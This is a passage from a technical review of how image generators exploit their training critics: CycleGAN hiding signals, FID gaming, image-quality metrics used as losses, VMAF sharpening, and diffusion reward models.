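Chu and colleagues added noise and JPEG compression to the maps only after training. Their tests therefore show where the signal was, but not where it would be if the networks had been trained with the same corruption.

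In principle, a CycleGAN could move its hidden signal to lower frequencies. *HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) trained one network to hide a string of bits in a picture and another to read it. During training, the picture was split into 8×8 blocks, and each block kept only the 25 lowest of its 64 brightness frequencies and even less of its color information. The networks learned to pass the message through what remained, and it also survived real JPEG compression. But the training objective directly rewarded recovering the message, and more robust hiding usually meant a shorter message or a more visible change. A CycleGAN that has to store a whole photograph may not be able to make that trade.

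The closest evidence from cycle-consistent networks comes from Gao and colleagues, who tried blurring, flipping, rotating and recoloring the edited face before reconstruction. The generator still hid information. Flips and color changes leave fine texture largely intact, so only the blur bears on this question. Gao and colleagues do not report the hidden signal's spectrum, so it is unclear whether the signal moved to lower frequencies or stayed where it was and became strong enough to survive the blur. Adding noise reduced the hiding, but the faces lost detail.

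### Giving the information a separate path

Another remedy is to remove the need to hide information. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, to store what the map cannot show. Gao and colleagues similarly added a direct connection to a generator for faces, which carries fine detail from the input to the end of the generator. They also added a discriminator that receives only high frequencies. Their FID was 4.04 with both parts, 5.22 without the connection and 5.34 without the extra discriminator.

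*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came closer to Chu and colleagues' proposal. Its network separates out features that have no counterpart in the other kind of picture and passes them directly to the second generator, while noise disrupts any signal hidden in the picture itself. In a test on brain scans, all the source scans showed healthy brains but 60% of the target scans showed tumors, so an ordinary discriminator favors translations with invented tumors. StegoGAN wrongly showed a tumor in 1.1 of every 10,000 pixels, compared with 21.9 for CycleGAN.

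The separate path needs its own limit, so Wu and colleagues penalize the network for each feature it sends that way. When they removed this penalty in a test on maps, FID rose from 77.3 to 271.1. They explain that the network could then send everything through the separate path without penalty, even what the map could show, which left the second generator with little to learn from the picture.

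## Fréchet Inception Distance and its dependence on ImageNet classes

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the measure behind many of the comparisons so far, is a learned critic. It relies on a frozen network trained for another purpose, so researchers can look for FID's weaknesses without training a generator. One group did this in 2022, after the first attempts to train generators directly against FID in 2020 and before others did so on a large scale in 2026.

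### From images to a distance

FID passes each image through Inception-V3, a network trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 classes, such as "seat belt" and "washbasin". Just before computing class scores, the network reduces the image to 2,048 numbers, called *features*. Each feature is an average over an 8×8 grid covering the image, so it reflects how strongly a pattern is present but not where.

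The next step is to fit a Gaussian, or normal distribution, to the features of the real images, with mean μ_r and covariance matrix Σ_r, and another to those of the generated images, with μ_g and Σ_g. FID is the distance between the two:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2)).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation.

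FID therefore rates a whole set of images, and its value depends on the size of the set. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same StyleGAN2 face generator scored 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, but 5.30 with 50,000 of each.

### What the features can leave out

FID can miss a difference between two sets of images in two ways. First, it compares only means and covariances, like the quadratic critic in the earlier example. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that for any distribution with some variation, there is another that FID cannot distinguish from it.

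Second, the features themselves may not register the difference. Inception was trained only to predict the right class, so its features need not keep information that doesn't help with this. ImageNet has no class for people or faces. A crooked eye in a portrait doesn't make the seat belt harder to recognize, so it may barely change the features. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues add that the features are only one linear step away from the class scores, and that ImageNet classifiers are known to rely more on texture than on shape.

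### Heat maps of the score

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first measured which parts of an image affect FID most. They computed the statistics of 49,999 StyleGAN2 images, added one more image, and used the gradient of FID to estimate how much each cell of the 8×8 grid affected the score. They then enlarged the grid to the size of the image to make a heat map.

On portraits, the most sensitive areas were usually outside the face. They coincided with whichever object Inception gave the highest probability, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a graduation cap, even though the heat maps did not use its class predictions. Cats do have ImageNet classes, and on pictures of cats the sensitive areas were mostly on the animal. As a check, the researchers added noise to either the more or the less sensitive half of each image's pixels. FID rose more when the noise was in the more sensitive half.

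*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* infers that a generator could lower its FID by matching how often real photographs trigger each class, without producing better faces. It calls such changes the *perceptual null space* of FID. The name is confusing because changes in a critic's null space leave its score the same, whereas these changes improve FID without making the images look better. Rewarding them is a misplaced preference, and FID's weak response to the face itself is an insensitivity.

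### Lowering FID by choosing among finished images

To test the idea, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues kept the generator fixed and changed only which of its images they used to compute FID. They sorted 50,000 real portraits by Inception's top predicted class, then drew StyleGAN2 images until each class had as many as in the real set, discarding extras. This lowered FID from 5.30 to 4.70.

The second test went beyond matching the top class. The researchers generated 250,000 candidate images and used gradient descent to find a weight for each that minimized FID. They then drew 50,000 images using these weights as probabilities. FID fell to 1.78, which would normally count as a major advance.

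If the images had really improved, similar distances based on other networks should have fallen too. The table shows how much each distance changed for images of faces. ResNet-50 is another ImageNet classifier, SwAV learned from images without class labels, and CLIP learned to match images with captions.

| Network supplying the features | Trained to name ImageNet classes | After matching top classes | After reweighting |
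|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | Yes | −11.3% | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | −8.5% | −37.0% |
| SwAV | No | −0.7% | −12.7% |
| CLIP | No | −0.7% | −4.3% |

The images with the highest and lowest weights contained visible artifacts in roughly equal proportions, so the method had not simply discarded the bad ones. Some of the improvement may be real, since a set of portraits with the right share of bow ties resembles the real photographs slightly better, but any real improvement is far smaller than the drop in FID suggests.

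Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses the same features as FID but compares their distributions in more detail. With the same weights, a version of KID that is sensitive to every difference between two feature distributions fell by 88%, although the researchers had not optimized it. The main problem was therefore not that FID compares only means and covariances.

Finally, they tested how many classes matter. They marked the N most likely classes for each image and reweighted the candidates to match how often these classes appeared, alone and together. FID dropped quickly even for small N and leveled off slightly above 1.78, while the CLIP distance hardly changed. Matching classes from the middle of Inception's ranking had much less effect. FID on faces therefore depends heavily on a handful of top classes per image, few of which are related to faces.

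These tests resemble best-of-N selection because they can only use images the generator already produces. They show that the exploit exists, but not that a generator would learn it during training.

### Discriminators that start from an ImageNet network

A generator might also learn this exploit by accident. *Projected GANs Converge Faster* (2021) introduced discriminators that classify images using features from a frozen, pretrained network, which greatly lowered FID. If that network was trained on ImageNet, the discriminator may be sensitive to the same classes as FID and train the generator to reproduce them.

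Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator used EfficientNet, another ImageNet classifier. They chose versions with similar FID and variety on faces. Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and StyleGAN2's CLIP distance was about 40% lower. People in an earlier study had also preferred StyleGAN2's faces. Projected FastGAN's FID therefore overstated the quality of its images.

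The comparison does not prove that the ImageNet features were the cause, because the two models also have different generators. The 2021 paper contains a more controlled test on pictures of churches, in which a discriminator using a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's method reached a slightly lower FID than one using the ImageNet version of the same network. ImageNet features are evidently not necessary for a low FID, at least on churches. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues claim only that some of Projected FastGAN's improvement came from reproducing ImageNet classes.

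Their finding also gave other researchers a way to check their own results. *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models* (2023) describes a compression model whose training relied on an ImageNet classifier. Its developers recalculated their results with SwAV features, and the improvement remained.

### Training directly against FID

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020) made one of the first attempts to train against FID, before the heat maps. In *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, they added FID to the training loss of SNGAN, which lowered the FID on small photographs from 21.8 to 11.5. When they removed the discriminator after 1,000 steps and continued with FID alone, unrealistic artifacts appeared. They suggest that the discriminator had been detecting and penalizing these artifacts.

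They also trained BigGAN on FID alone. It gave a beak to a bird that lacked one and a head to a headless dog, which are real improvements, but some dogs ended up with two heads. The formula helps explain why. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that FID pushes each image's features along the map that turns the Gaussian fitted to generated features into the one fitted to real features. Suppose that one feature measures how much "head" an image contains, and that it averages 0.6 in real images and 0.5 in generated ones, with equal spread. The map then adds 0.1 to this feature in every generated image, including those that already have a head. The features are averages over the image, so they do not record whether the extra head is in a sensible place.

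FID needs tens of thousands of images for a reliable estimate, but a training step usually handles about a thousand at most. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, solved this by keeping running averages of the feature statistics over many steps and computing gradients only for the current batch. Applying the method to pMF-B, a model that generates an ImageNet-style picture in one pass, lowered its FID from 3.31 to 0.81. This is a better score than the 1.68 for real photographs held out from training.

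Yang and colleagues also measured the Fréchet distance in the features of networks other than Inception. They divided each result by the distance for the held-out photographs, so real images score 1. The table shows these ratios for pMF-B after training against different networks. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, SigLIP learned from captions as CLIP did, and MAE learned to fill in missing parts of images. None of these versions of pMF-B trained against DINOv2 or CLIP.

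| Trained against | Inception ratio | DINOv2 ratio | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.98 | 10.13 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 21.07 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 4.27 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.56 | 4.65 | 9.81 |

Training against Inception reduced Inception's ratio by 76% but CLIP's by only 10%. Yang and colleagues judged the resulting images better than the original model's, but not as good as those from models trained against newer networks. Those models often had much worse FID. In a study with 17 participants, people preferred the models trained against all three networks to the originals, but still preferred real photographs. The study did not include models trained against Inception alone.

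JiT-B, a diffusion model that normally takes 50 steps, learned to generate images in one step and lowered its FID from 3.71 to 0.76, but its average ratio over six networks worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. The switch to one step was not the main cause of this increase, because training JiT-B against the three networks together reduced the average to 5.53 while still generating images in one step.

In a stress test, Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual and also optimized *Inception Score*, which is high when Inception confidently assigns images to a wide range of classes. The score reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and FID was still better than the original model's, at 2.09. But the images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colors, and the six-network average rose from 13.70 to 50.66.

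Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call this problem *Fréchet hacking*. When they continued training JiT-B against Inception, its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. The exploit can therefore get worse late in training even as FID keeps improving.

*Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (2026) extends the method to models that build images from discrete tokens, and *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) extends it to the decoders of latent models.

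### Changing the features or the comparison

Zhang and colleagues kept Inception's features but replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture of four, which describes the distribution in more detail. After a short training run on pMF-B, the six-network average was 11.33, compared with 13.05 for ordinary FID training. In Yang and colleagues' longer runs, adding SigLIP and MAE to Inception reduced the average from 10.81 to 4.20. The choice of features seems to matter more than the number of Gaussians, although the average is biased toward the second method because it includes all three networks used in training. The fall in the CLIP ratio from 21.07 to 9.81 is better evidence because CLIP was not used in training, but CLIP and SigLIP both learned from captions and may share some weaknesses.

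Newer features do not always match human judgment better than Inception's. *Anomaly Score* (2023) compared distances with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. A good distance should fall as these mistakes become more common, and the correlation was −0.71 with Inception's features but −0.54 with DINOv2's. However, *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites earlier findings that FID underrates diffusion models on faces compared with human judgment.

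### How much the 2022 measurements predicted

The reweighting test implied that a generator trained against FID could lower it a great deal with little improvement in CLIP's features. Yang and colleagues' results four years later agree well with this. The prediction was not entirely new, since Mathiasen and Hvilshøj had already seen artifacts in 2020. The preference study was available before the heat maps, so the Projected FastGAN result was not a forecast.

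The heat maps were much less useful for predicting what the exploit would look like. Based on them, one would expect a face generator to reproduce the right number of seat belts and bow ties. The 2026 experiments mostly used ImageNet pictures, whose subjects do have classes, and generators that received a class label for each image. These generators probably had little left to gain by matching the top classes, and their visible flaws were artifacts and unnatural colors instead.

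The generator also affects which exploit appears, so knowing FID alone is not enough to predict it. Chen used no generator and instead adjusted the pixels of 512 small images, starting from noise, until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs. Both values are high because the sets are small, and the optimized images had an advantage because they were fitted to the same reference photographs. Yang and colleagues' generators, which started from a trained model and changed slowly, produced recognizable and often better pictures against the same critic.

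Gao and colleagues came closer to identifying a specific exploit. They froze the generator pMF-B and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to all its images. The pattern they found reduced FID from 3.31 to 2.56 and was clearly visible as fine-grained noise. This result identifies a feature that a generator might exploit and the direction in which it would change. One could test this by training the generator against FID and checking whether the same pattern develops.

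For faces, a forecast could be more specific, because Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had already counted how often Inception assigned real and StyleGAN2 portraits to each class. Differences between the counts indicate which accessories are too rare in the generated portraits, and training StyleGAN2 against FID should make those accessories more common.

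## Image quality metrics used as training losses

Some generators have a known target for each output. A denoising network, for example, trains on clean photographs with noise added, so developers can compare each output with the original. A *full-reference metric* scores one image against its target, whereas FID rates a whole set of images and a prompt-matching score rates how well an image fits a prompt. Like FID, a full-reference metric stays fixed during training.

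### SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS

*SSIM*, the structural similarity index, compares the two images in small windows, such as 8×8 pixels. For windows x and y with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_xy, it is

SSIM = (2μ_xμ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂) / ((μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. The value is 1 only if the windows are identical, and the image's score is the average over all windows. Suppose a window has a mean brightness of 100 and a variance of 400. Brightening every pixel by 10 and adding random noise with a variance of 100 both produce a squared error of 100 per pixel. SSIM is about 0.995 for the brighter window and 0.90 for the noisy one, which is closer to how most people would rate them. A version called MS-SSIM makes the comparison at several scales.

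*LPIPS* is a perceptual loss that compares two images' features in VGG, an object-recognition network, using weights fitted to human judgments. *DISTS* compares features from a variant of VGG in a way similar to SSIM, and is designed to tolerate changes such as replacing one patch of grass with another.

Researchers usually validate such metrics on photographs that they have damaged in standard ways and asked people to rate. The LIVE benchmark, for example, contains 779 damaged versions of 29 photographs, with five types of damage, including blur, noise and JPEG compression. A high correlation with the ratings means the metric ranks images with these types of damage much as people do. But a network in training can change every pixel, and training favors any change that improves the score, so the network can produce kinds of damage the benchmark doesn't include.

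The network also usually can't recover the original exactly, because noise or blur has destroyed some of the information. Even if the original gets the best possible score, training can only select among imperfect images, and the one that scores best may look worse than the others.

### Maximum differentiation

Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, proposed searching for images on which two metrics disagree as much as possible. They illustrated this with two models of the perceived contrast of a gray square on a darker background. The first model uses the difference in brightness, and the second divides that difference by the background's brightness.

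Suppose brightness can range from 10 to 100. A square of 30 on a background of 10 and a square of 100 on a background of 80 both differ from their backgrounds by 20, but the ratios of that difference to the background are 2 and 0.25. If people see much more contrast in one than the other, the difference model is wrong. To test the ratio model, one can compare 20 on 10 with 100 on 50, which have the same ratio but differences of 10 and 50.

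Photographs have too many pixels to find such pairs by hand, so the method uses gradients. To change metric M₂ while keeping M₁ fixed:

1. Add random noise to the original photograph.
2. Compute the gradients of the two metrics at the current image, g₁ and g₂.
3. Remove the part of g₂ that would change M₁, which leaves g = g₂ − (g₂·g₁ / g₁·g₁) g₁.
4. Take a small step along g to raise M₂, or against it to lower M₂.
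5. Move along g₁ until M₁ returns to its starting value.
6. Repeat until the image stops changing.

Wang and Simoncelli used this method to compare SSIM with squared error on 10 photographs at 10 noise levels. Five people, one of them an author, picked the better image in each of 200 pairs. At medium and high noise levels, they could easily tell apart images with the same squared error and very different SSIM. Images with the same SSIM were harder to tell apart, and at high noise levels people disagreed about which was better. SSIM was therefore the better metric, but it failed in some cases. One image with conspicuous damage in a few small areas had the same SSIM as a better-looking image. This is possible because SSIM averages over windows, so many good windows can compensate for a few very bad ones.

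Such pairs show defects that a network trained on SSIM could produce without penalty, though it wouldn't necessarily produce them. The search can also miss weaknesses that the two metrics share, and it may find images that no practical network would generate. *Group MAD Competition* avoided unnatural images by selecting pairs from 94,880 damaged photographs. This makes the comparison of metrics more realistic but less useful for predicting exploits, because it can't reveal new kinds of damage.

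### Eigen-distortions

Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, developed a method that needs only one metric. It applies to metrics that turn an image into a list of responses and measure the distance between two lists. Let A be the matrix of rates at which each response changes with each pixel. If u is a small change to the image, the squared distance between the old and new responses is approximately

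uᵀ S u, where S = AᵀA.

S is the metric's *sensitivity matrix*. Among changes of a given size, one along the eigenvector of S with the largest eigenvalue affects the responses most, and one along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue affects them least. These two changes are the *eigen-distortions*, the metric's predictions of the most and least noticeable changes. The metric predicts that a change along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ becomes noticeable at a size proportional to 1/√λ.

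For example, suppose an image has two pixels, p and q, and a metric has two responses, p + q and 0.1(p − q). Then

A = [1, 1; 0.1, −0.1] and S = [1.01, 0.99; 0.99, 1.01],

with semicolons separating the rows. Brightening both pixels equally is the eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 2.00. Brightening one and darkening the other has an eigenvalue of 0.02, which is 100 times smaller. The metric thus predicts that the second change must be ten times as large as the first for people to notice it.

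For a photograph with a million pixels, S would have a trillion entries. *Power iteration* avoids storing it, because it only needs the product of S with one image at a time:

1. Start with random noise, multiply it by S and rescale the result to length 1. Repeat until it stops changing. This gives the most noticeable distortion and its eigenvalue, λ_max.
2. Repeat the procedure with S − λ_max·I, where I is the identity matrix. This gives the least noticeable distortion.

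In the example, the matrix in the second step is [−0.99, 0.99; 0.99, −0.99]. Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (−0.99, 0.99), which already points in the right direction.

Berardino and colleagues then tested the predictions on people, using six photographs. In each trial, a participant saw the original and a distorted version for one second each and chose the more distorted one. The researchers varied the strength of the distortion to find the threshold at which people were right 75% of the time. If a metric is good, people should have a high threshold for the distortion it predicts is least noticeable and a low threshold for the one it predicts is most noticeable, so the researchers scored each metric by the logarithm of the ratio between the two thresholds.

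"Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations" compares several metrics trained on the same human ratings. On held-out images, the correlation with the ratings was 0.86 for a generic network with 436,908 parameters, 0.84 for a weighted combination of VGG's layers, and 0.82 for a 12-parameter model of early human vision. But the vision model's eigen-distortions, the image changes it predicts are most and least noticeable, matched human sensitivity much better than the networks' did. Even a simplified version of the vision model, with a correlation of only 0.74, did better than both networks. The correlations therefore ranked these metrics in the wrong order for unfamiliar distortions.

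They also tested individual layers of VGG. People generally found the distortions that deeper layers predicted would be least noticeable easier to see than the equivalent distortions from shallower layers. A loss that used only deep layers would penalize some visible damage very weakly.

No generator was trained against these metrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would produce the distortion its metric is least sensitive to. The method also describes only small changes near the original image. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out that the method ignores all eigenvectors other than the two extremes. This matters for forecasting because a metric may be nearly as insensitive to thousands of other changes, some of which may be easier for the generator to produce.

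### Networks trained with eleven metrics

In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) trained networks against 11 such metrics on four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging small images and decompressing heavily compressed ones. For each task, they first trained a network on *mean absolute error*, the L1 loss from pix2pix, and then continued training it with each metric separately. In 43 of the 44 cases, the resulting network scored better on its own metric than the networks trained on the other metrics did, so bad images were usually not due to failed optimization.

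Twenty-five people compared pairs of outputs on 20 test photographs. They preferred networks trained on MS-SSIM or mean absolute error for removing noise, and networks trained on DISTS or LPIPS for the other three tasks. Mean absolute error did better than many of the more elaborate metrics, and MS-SSIM was not significantly better than it on any task.

For each metric, the table shows the rank correlation with human ratings on TID2013, a standard benchmark, and the share of votes the metric matched when people compared the deblurred images. Guessing would match 50%. *Ringing* means ripples alongside edges.

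| Metric | Correlation on TID2013 | Agreement on deblurred images | Typical artifact after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.89 | 47% | Ringing |
| FSIM | 0.85 | 49% | Ringing |
| DISTS | 0.83 | 79% | Leftover noise in smooth areas |
| GMSD | 0.82 | 45% | Ringing, dark images |
| MS-SSIM | 0.82 | 57% | Blur |
| NLPD | 0.81 | 51% | Blur, color shifts |
| Most Apparent Distortion | 0.74 | 67% | White dots |
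| CW-SSIM | 0.73 | 65% | Blur, repeating patterns |
| LPIPS | 0.67 | 79% | Leftover noise in smooth areas |
| VIF | 0.65 | 61% | Exaggerated contrast |

VSI had the highest correlation on the benchmark but did slightly worse than guessing on the deblurred images. LPIPS had nearly the lowest correlation but did very well on those images. Some of the image pairs included an output trained on the metric being tested, which lowers agreement if that output scores well and looks bad. The benchmark cannot detect this failure because it contains no such outputs.

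### Artifacts that follow from a metric's formula

Ding and colleagues explained most of these artifacts by how the metrics work, but only after seeing them. Some would have been much easier to predict than others.

Blur is the easiest artifact to predict, because pixel error favors an average of the possible sharp images, as it did in pix2pix. Ding and colleagues explain the blur from MS-SSIM and NLPD in the same way.

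GMSD compares only how steeply brightness changes around each pixel. Adding the same amount to every pixel leaves these slopes unchanged, so overall brightness is in the metric's null space. One could have predicted brightness errors from this, but not that the images would be too dark rather than too bright. Ringing is harder to predict. VSI, FSIM and GMSD all depend heavily on these slopes, and ripples can imitate the slopes of real detail, but so can many other patterns. Most Apparent Distortion compares simple statistics of filtered images, which many wrong images share, and nothing in its formula would lead one to expect white dots in particular.

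For VIF, however, the formula gives both the feature and the direction. VIF estimates how much information about the original a viewer could get from the output, divided by how much they could get from the original itself. If the output is the original with its contrast multiplied by g, the ratio in each area is

log₂(1 + g²R) / log₂(1 + R),

where R is the strength of the signal relative to the noise in human vision. With R = 3, raising contrast by half increases the ratio from 1 to 1.48. A network trained on VIF should therefore exaggerate contrast, and in most of the experiments it did.

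Ding and colleagues also ran a test that requires no generator. Starting from noise or a compressed photograph, they adjusted the pixels directly to optimize each of 17 metrics. Optimizing MS-SSIM, NLPD or DISTS recovered the original image. Optimizing many of the others produced an image that scored much better than the starting point but looked worse, because these metrics map very different images to the same internal representation.

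Ding and colleagues used this test to choose metrics for the main experiment, but it also roughly indicates which metrics will cause artifacts. They list CW-SSIM, Most Apparent Distortion, FSIM, GMSD and VSI as sensitive to the starting image, and networks trained on these five produced the ringing, white dots and repeating patterns. A metric that recovers the original in the test can still produce blur when used to train a network, because the test lets every pixel change freely, while a network has to work from incomplete information. The researchers say the artifacts may also depend on the network's architecture and training method.

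### VMAF and the reward for sharpening

VIF is also part of *VMAF*, a metric Netflix developed to measure the quality of compressed video. VMAF uses a model fitted to human ratings to combine VIF with other measurements into a score, normally from 0 to 100. Sharpening and contrast changes can raise this score, which became clear as developers began to optimize their video for VMAF.

Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a Netflix memo, traces this to two of VMAF's components. One is the VIF formula above. The other measures lost detail and normally doesn't count detail stronger than the original's, but it makes an exception when it detects a contrast change. Li applied two common operations to one video frame and turned off the limit of 100:

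| Frame | VMAF | VMAF with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast spread by histogram equalization | 144.0 | 78.7 |

The correction, *no enhancement gain* (NEG), limits g to 1 in VIF and applies a similar limit to the other component. It can reverse a comparison between encoders. A compressed frame scored 104.8 with an encoder setting designed to maximize VMAF and 95.1 without it. NEG lowered these scores to 87.7 and 93.4, respectively.

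VMAF gives sharpened video higher scores, which is partly justified because moderate sharpening can make a video look better. Li objects that VMAF overestimates quality when developers sharpen too much, and that the score gain from sharpening has nothing to do with compression. NEG removes the score gain from enhancement, whether or not the enhancement makes the video look better.

NEG left VMAF's correlation with human ratings unchanged on two datasets of compressed video. This shows that the correction did no harm in ordinary use, but also that those datasets could not have revealed the flaw it corrects. Someone could have found the flaw by reading VMAF's formula, or by sharpening a single frame and scoring it again.

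This preference is predictable enough that an encoder can exploit it without computing VMAF. StreamingMeme describes a mode for the SVT-AV1 encoder that does this by sharpening the picture. Training a neural network on VMAF is less direct because, as slides from Netflix (2019) note, the metric is not differentiable. Researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate it. A generator trained on the imitation could exploit the imitation's errors as well as VMAF's.

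In June 2026, Netflix released a new version of the metric. Bampis, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *VMAF v1* that the old version was also not sensitive enough to blocky compression artifacts, so it tended to favor higher resolutions at low bitrates even when the artifacts were annoying. The new version adds a measure of these artifacts and, according to thenote.app's summary of the announcement, turns NEG on by default.

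### Tuning a loss with the optimizer in the loop

A holographic display uses a panel of pixels to shape laser light into a three-dimensional image. Interference between the light waves leaves a grainy pattern called *speckle*, which no setting of the panel can remove completely. In *HoOPOE*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked for a loss that would make speckle less visible. Instead of a generator network, they used gradient descent to adjust the panel's pixels separately for each hologram.

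*CVVDP* is a metric that models human sensitivity to color, fine detail and flicker. It reports quality in *just-objectionable differences* (JOD), where a gap of 1 JOD means 75% of people would prefer the higher-scoring image. Chen and colleagues optimized one hologram for CVVDP and another for their own loss. The first scored more than 1 JOD higher on CVVDP, although the second looked better to the researchers.

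They attribute this to the data used to calibrate such metrics, which consist of natural images with damage like blur or color changes. These data lack the patterns that appear when an optimizer adjusts a hologram, and no large set of human ratings exists for those patterns. Runs from different starting points reached similarly good scores, so the optimizer had not simply become stuck.

Their own loss, HoOPOE, is much simpler. It splits the image into three color channels and each channel into four bands of spatial frequency, then adds up the squared errors with a separate weight for each of the 12 combinations. They chose the weights by trial and error:

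1. A search algorithm proposes 12 weights.
2. Gradient descent optimizes complete holograms using the loss with those weights.
3. CVVDP scores the finished holograms.
4. The algorithm uses the score to propose better weights.

They ran 1,300 trials, using five photographs as targets. Relying on CVVDP was probably less risky here than in its earlier failure, because the search could adjust only 12 weights and two training settings instead of millions of pixels. Changing so few numbers presumably cannot produce most of the images that exploit CVVDP. The same critic can therefore be unsafe for one optimizer and useful for another, and testing the critic alone would not reveal this difference.

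For video, HoOPOE has three more weights, for errors that change at different speeds. It has few enough weights that people could judge the results. The researchers generated holograms with 50 combinations of weights and chose the winner in a knockout tournament.

Twelve people then compared holograms of five new scenes, made with HoOPOE and other losses, in 4,362 pairs. They preferred HoOPOE to the next best loss 68% of the time on average. They saw simulations of the holograms on an ordinary screen, but HoOPOE also did better in photographs of a real holographic display. The study didn't include holograms optimized for CVVDP, which had done worse in the researchers' own trials, so there is no comparable figure for how many people would reject them.

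Chen and colleagues also tried adding more features of human vision to HoOPOE, such as the way strong patterns hide weaker ones nearby. This made the holograms worse, so a more realistic model of vision is not necessarily a better loss.

Tuning this way doesn't require predicting an exploit, because weights that lead to bad holograms get low scores, provided CVVDP detects the damage. But it takes hundreds of complete optimization runs. That is practical for holograms, where tuning takes about six hours for each display setup, but it would take far too much compute if every trial meant training a large generator.

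## Text-to-image models trained on reward models

A prompt such as "six turtles" has no single correct picture to compare the output with, so developers train text-to-image generators on reward models that score a picture alone or with its prompt. Most of these generators are diffusion models.

### Training a diffusion model on a score

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more probable, but the probability of a diffusion model's finished picture is hard to compute. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate action. At each step, the network predicts the average next image and the sampler adds Gaussian noise, so the probability of the step has a simple formula. Their method, DDPO, repeats three steps:

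1. Generate 256 pictures in 50 denoising steps each, and store the intermediate images.
2. Score the finished pictures, then subtract the average score for the same prompt and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Adjust the weights so that the denoising steps behind high scores become more probable and those behind low scores less so.

The direction of the update is

E[ Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ],

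where c is the prompt, xₜ is the image with t steps left and r is the score. The scorer only has to return a number.

If the scorer is a neural network, training can also pass its gradient back through the picture and the denoising steps, as in DRaFT (*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, 2023). A common version saves memory by passing the gradient through only the last one or two steps. A third method, ReNO, keeps the generator's weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the random noise it starts from.

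Optimization can go too far with all three. *ROCM* (2025) weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model and found that people's preference for the pictures rose, then fell. Black and colleagues used no such penalty and chose the last good version of each model by eye.

### What the scorers learned from

*Aesthetic predictors* rate a picture without using its prompt. Black and colleagues used one that applies a linear formula to CLIP features and was trained on 176,000 human ratings. *Human preference models* are trained on people's choices between pictures, as text reward models are trained on choices between responses. PickScore and HPS are adapted from CLIP, and ImageReward from BLIP, which also relates images to text. *Prompt checkers* test whether a picture contains what the prompt describes, using either an object detector or a vision-language model, which can answer questions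 about a picture.

Knowing a scorer's training data can be enough to predict roughly what a generator will exploit. The highest-rated pictures in the aesthetic predictor's data were mostly artwork, and when Black and colleagues trained an image model on the predictor's score, its realistic animals became drawings.

But the generator can drift the same way for other reasons. Training on a prompt checker also made nearly all pictures more cartoon-like. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator may have learned to associate their prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", with cartoons, or that the checker may recognize simple drawings more easily. Scoring a photograph and a cartoon of the same scene would help distinguish between these explanations.

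*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warned that training on PickScore might produce more sexual images even for innocent prompts, because PickScore's users could write any prompt they liked, whereas HPSv2's developers used ChatGPT to clean up many of theirs. Three months later, *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo et al., 2026) reported that optimizing the starting noise for PickScore raised the share of images classified as unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

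### Writing the number instead of drawing it

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, March 2021) describes units inside CLIP that respond to the same idea in different forms. One responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the character Spider-Man. Writing in a picture can therefore override what the picture shows. According to OpenAI's summary, one unit responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and activating it can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder describes an apple that CLIP labeled an iPod because of a handwritten note. The researchers called these *typographic attacks*.

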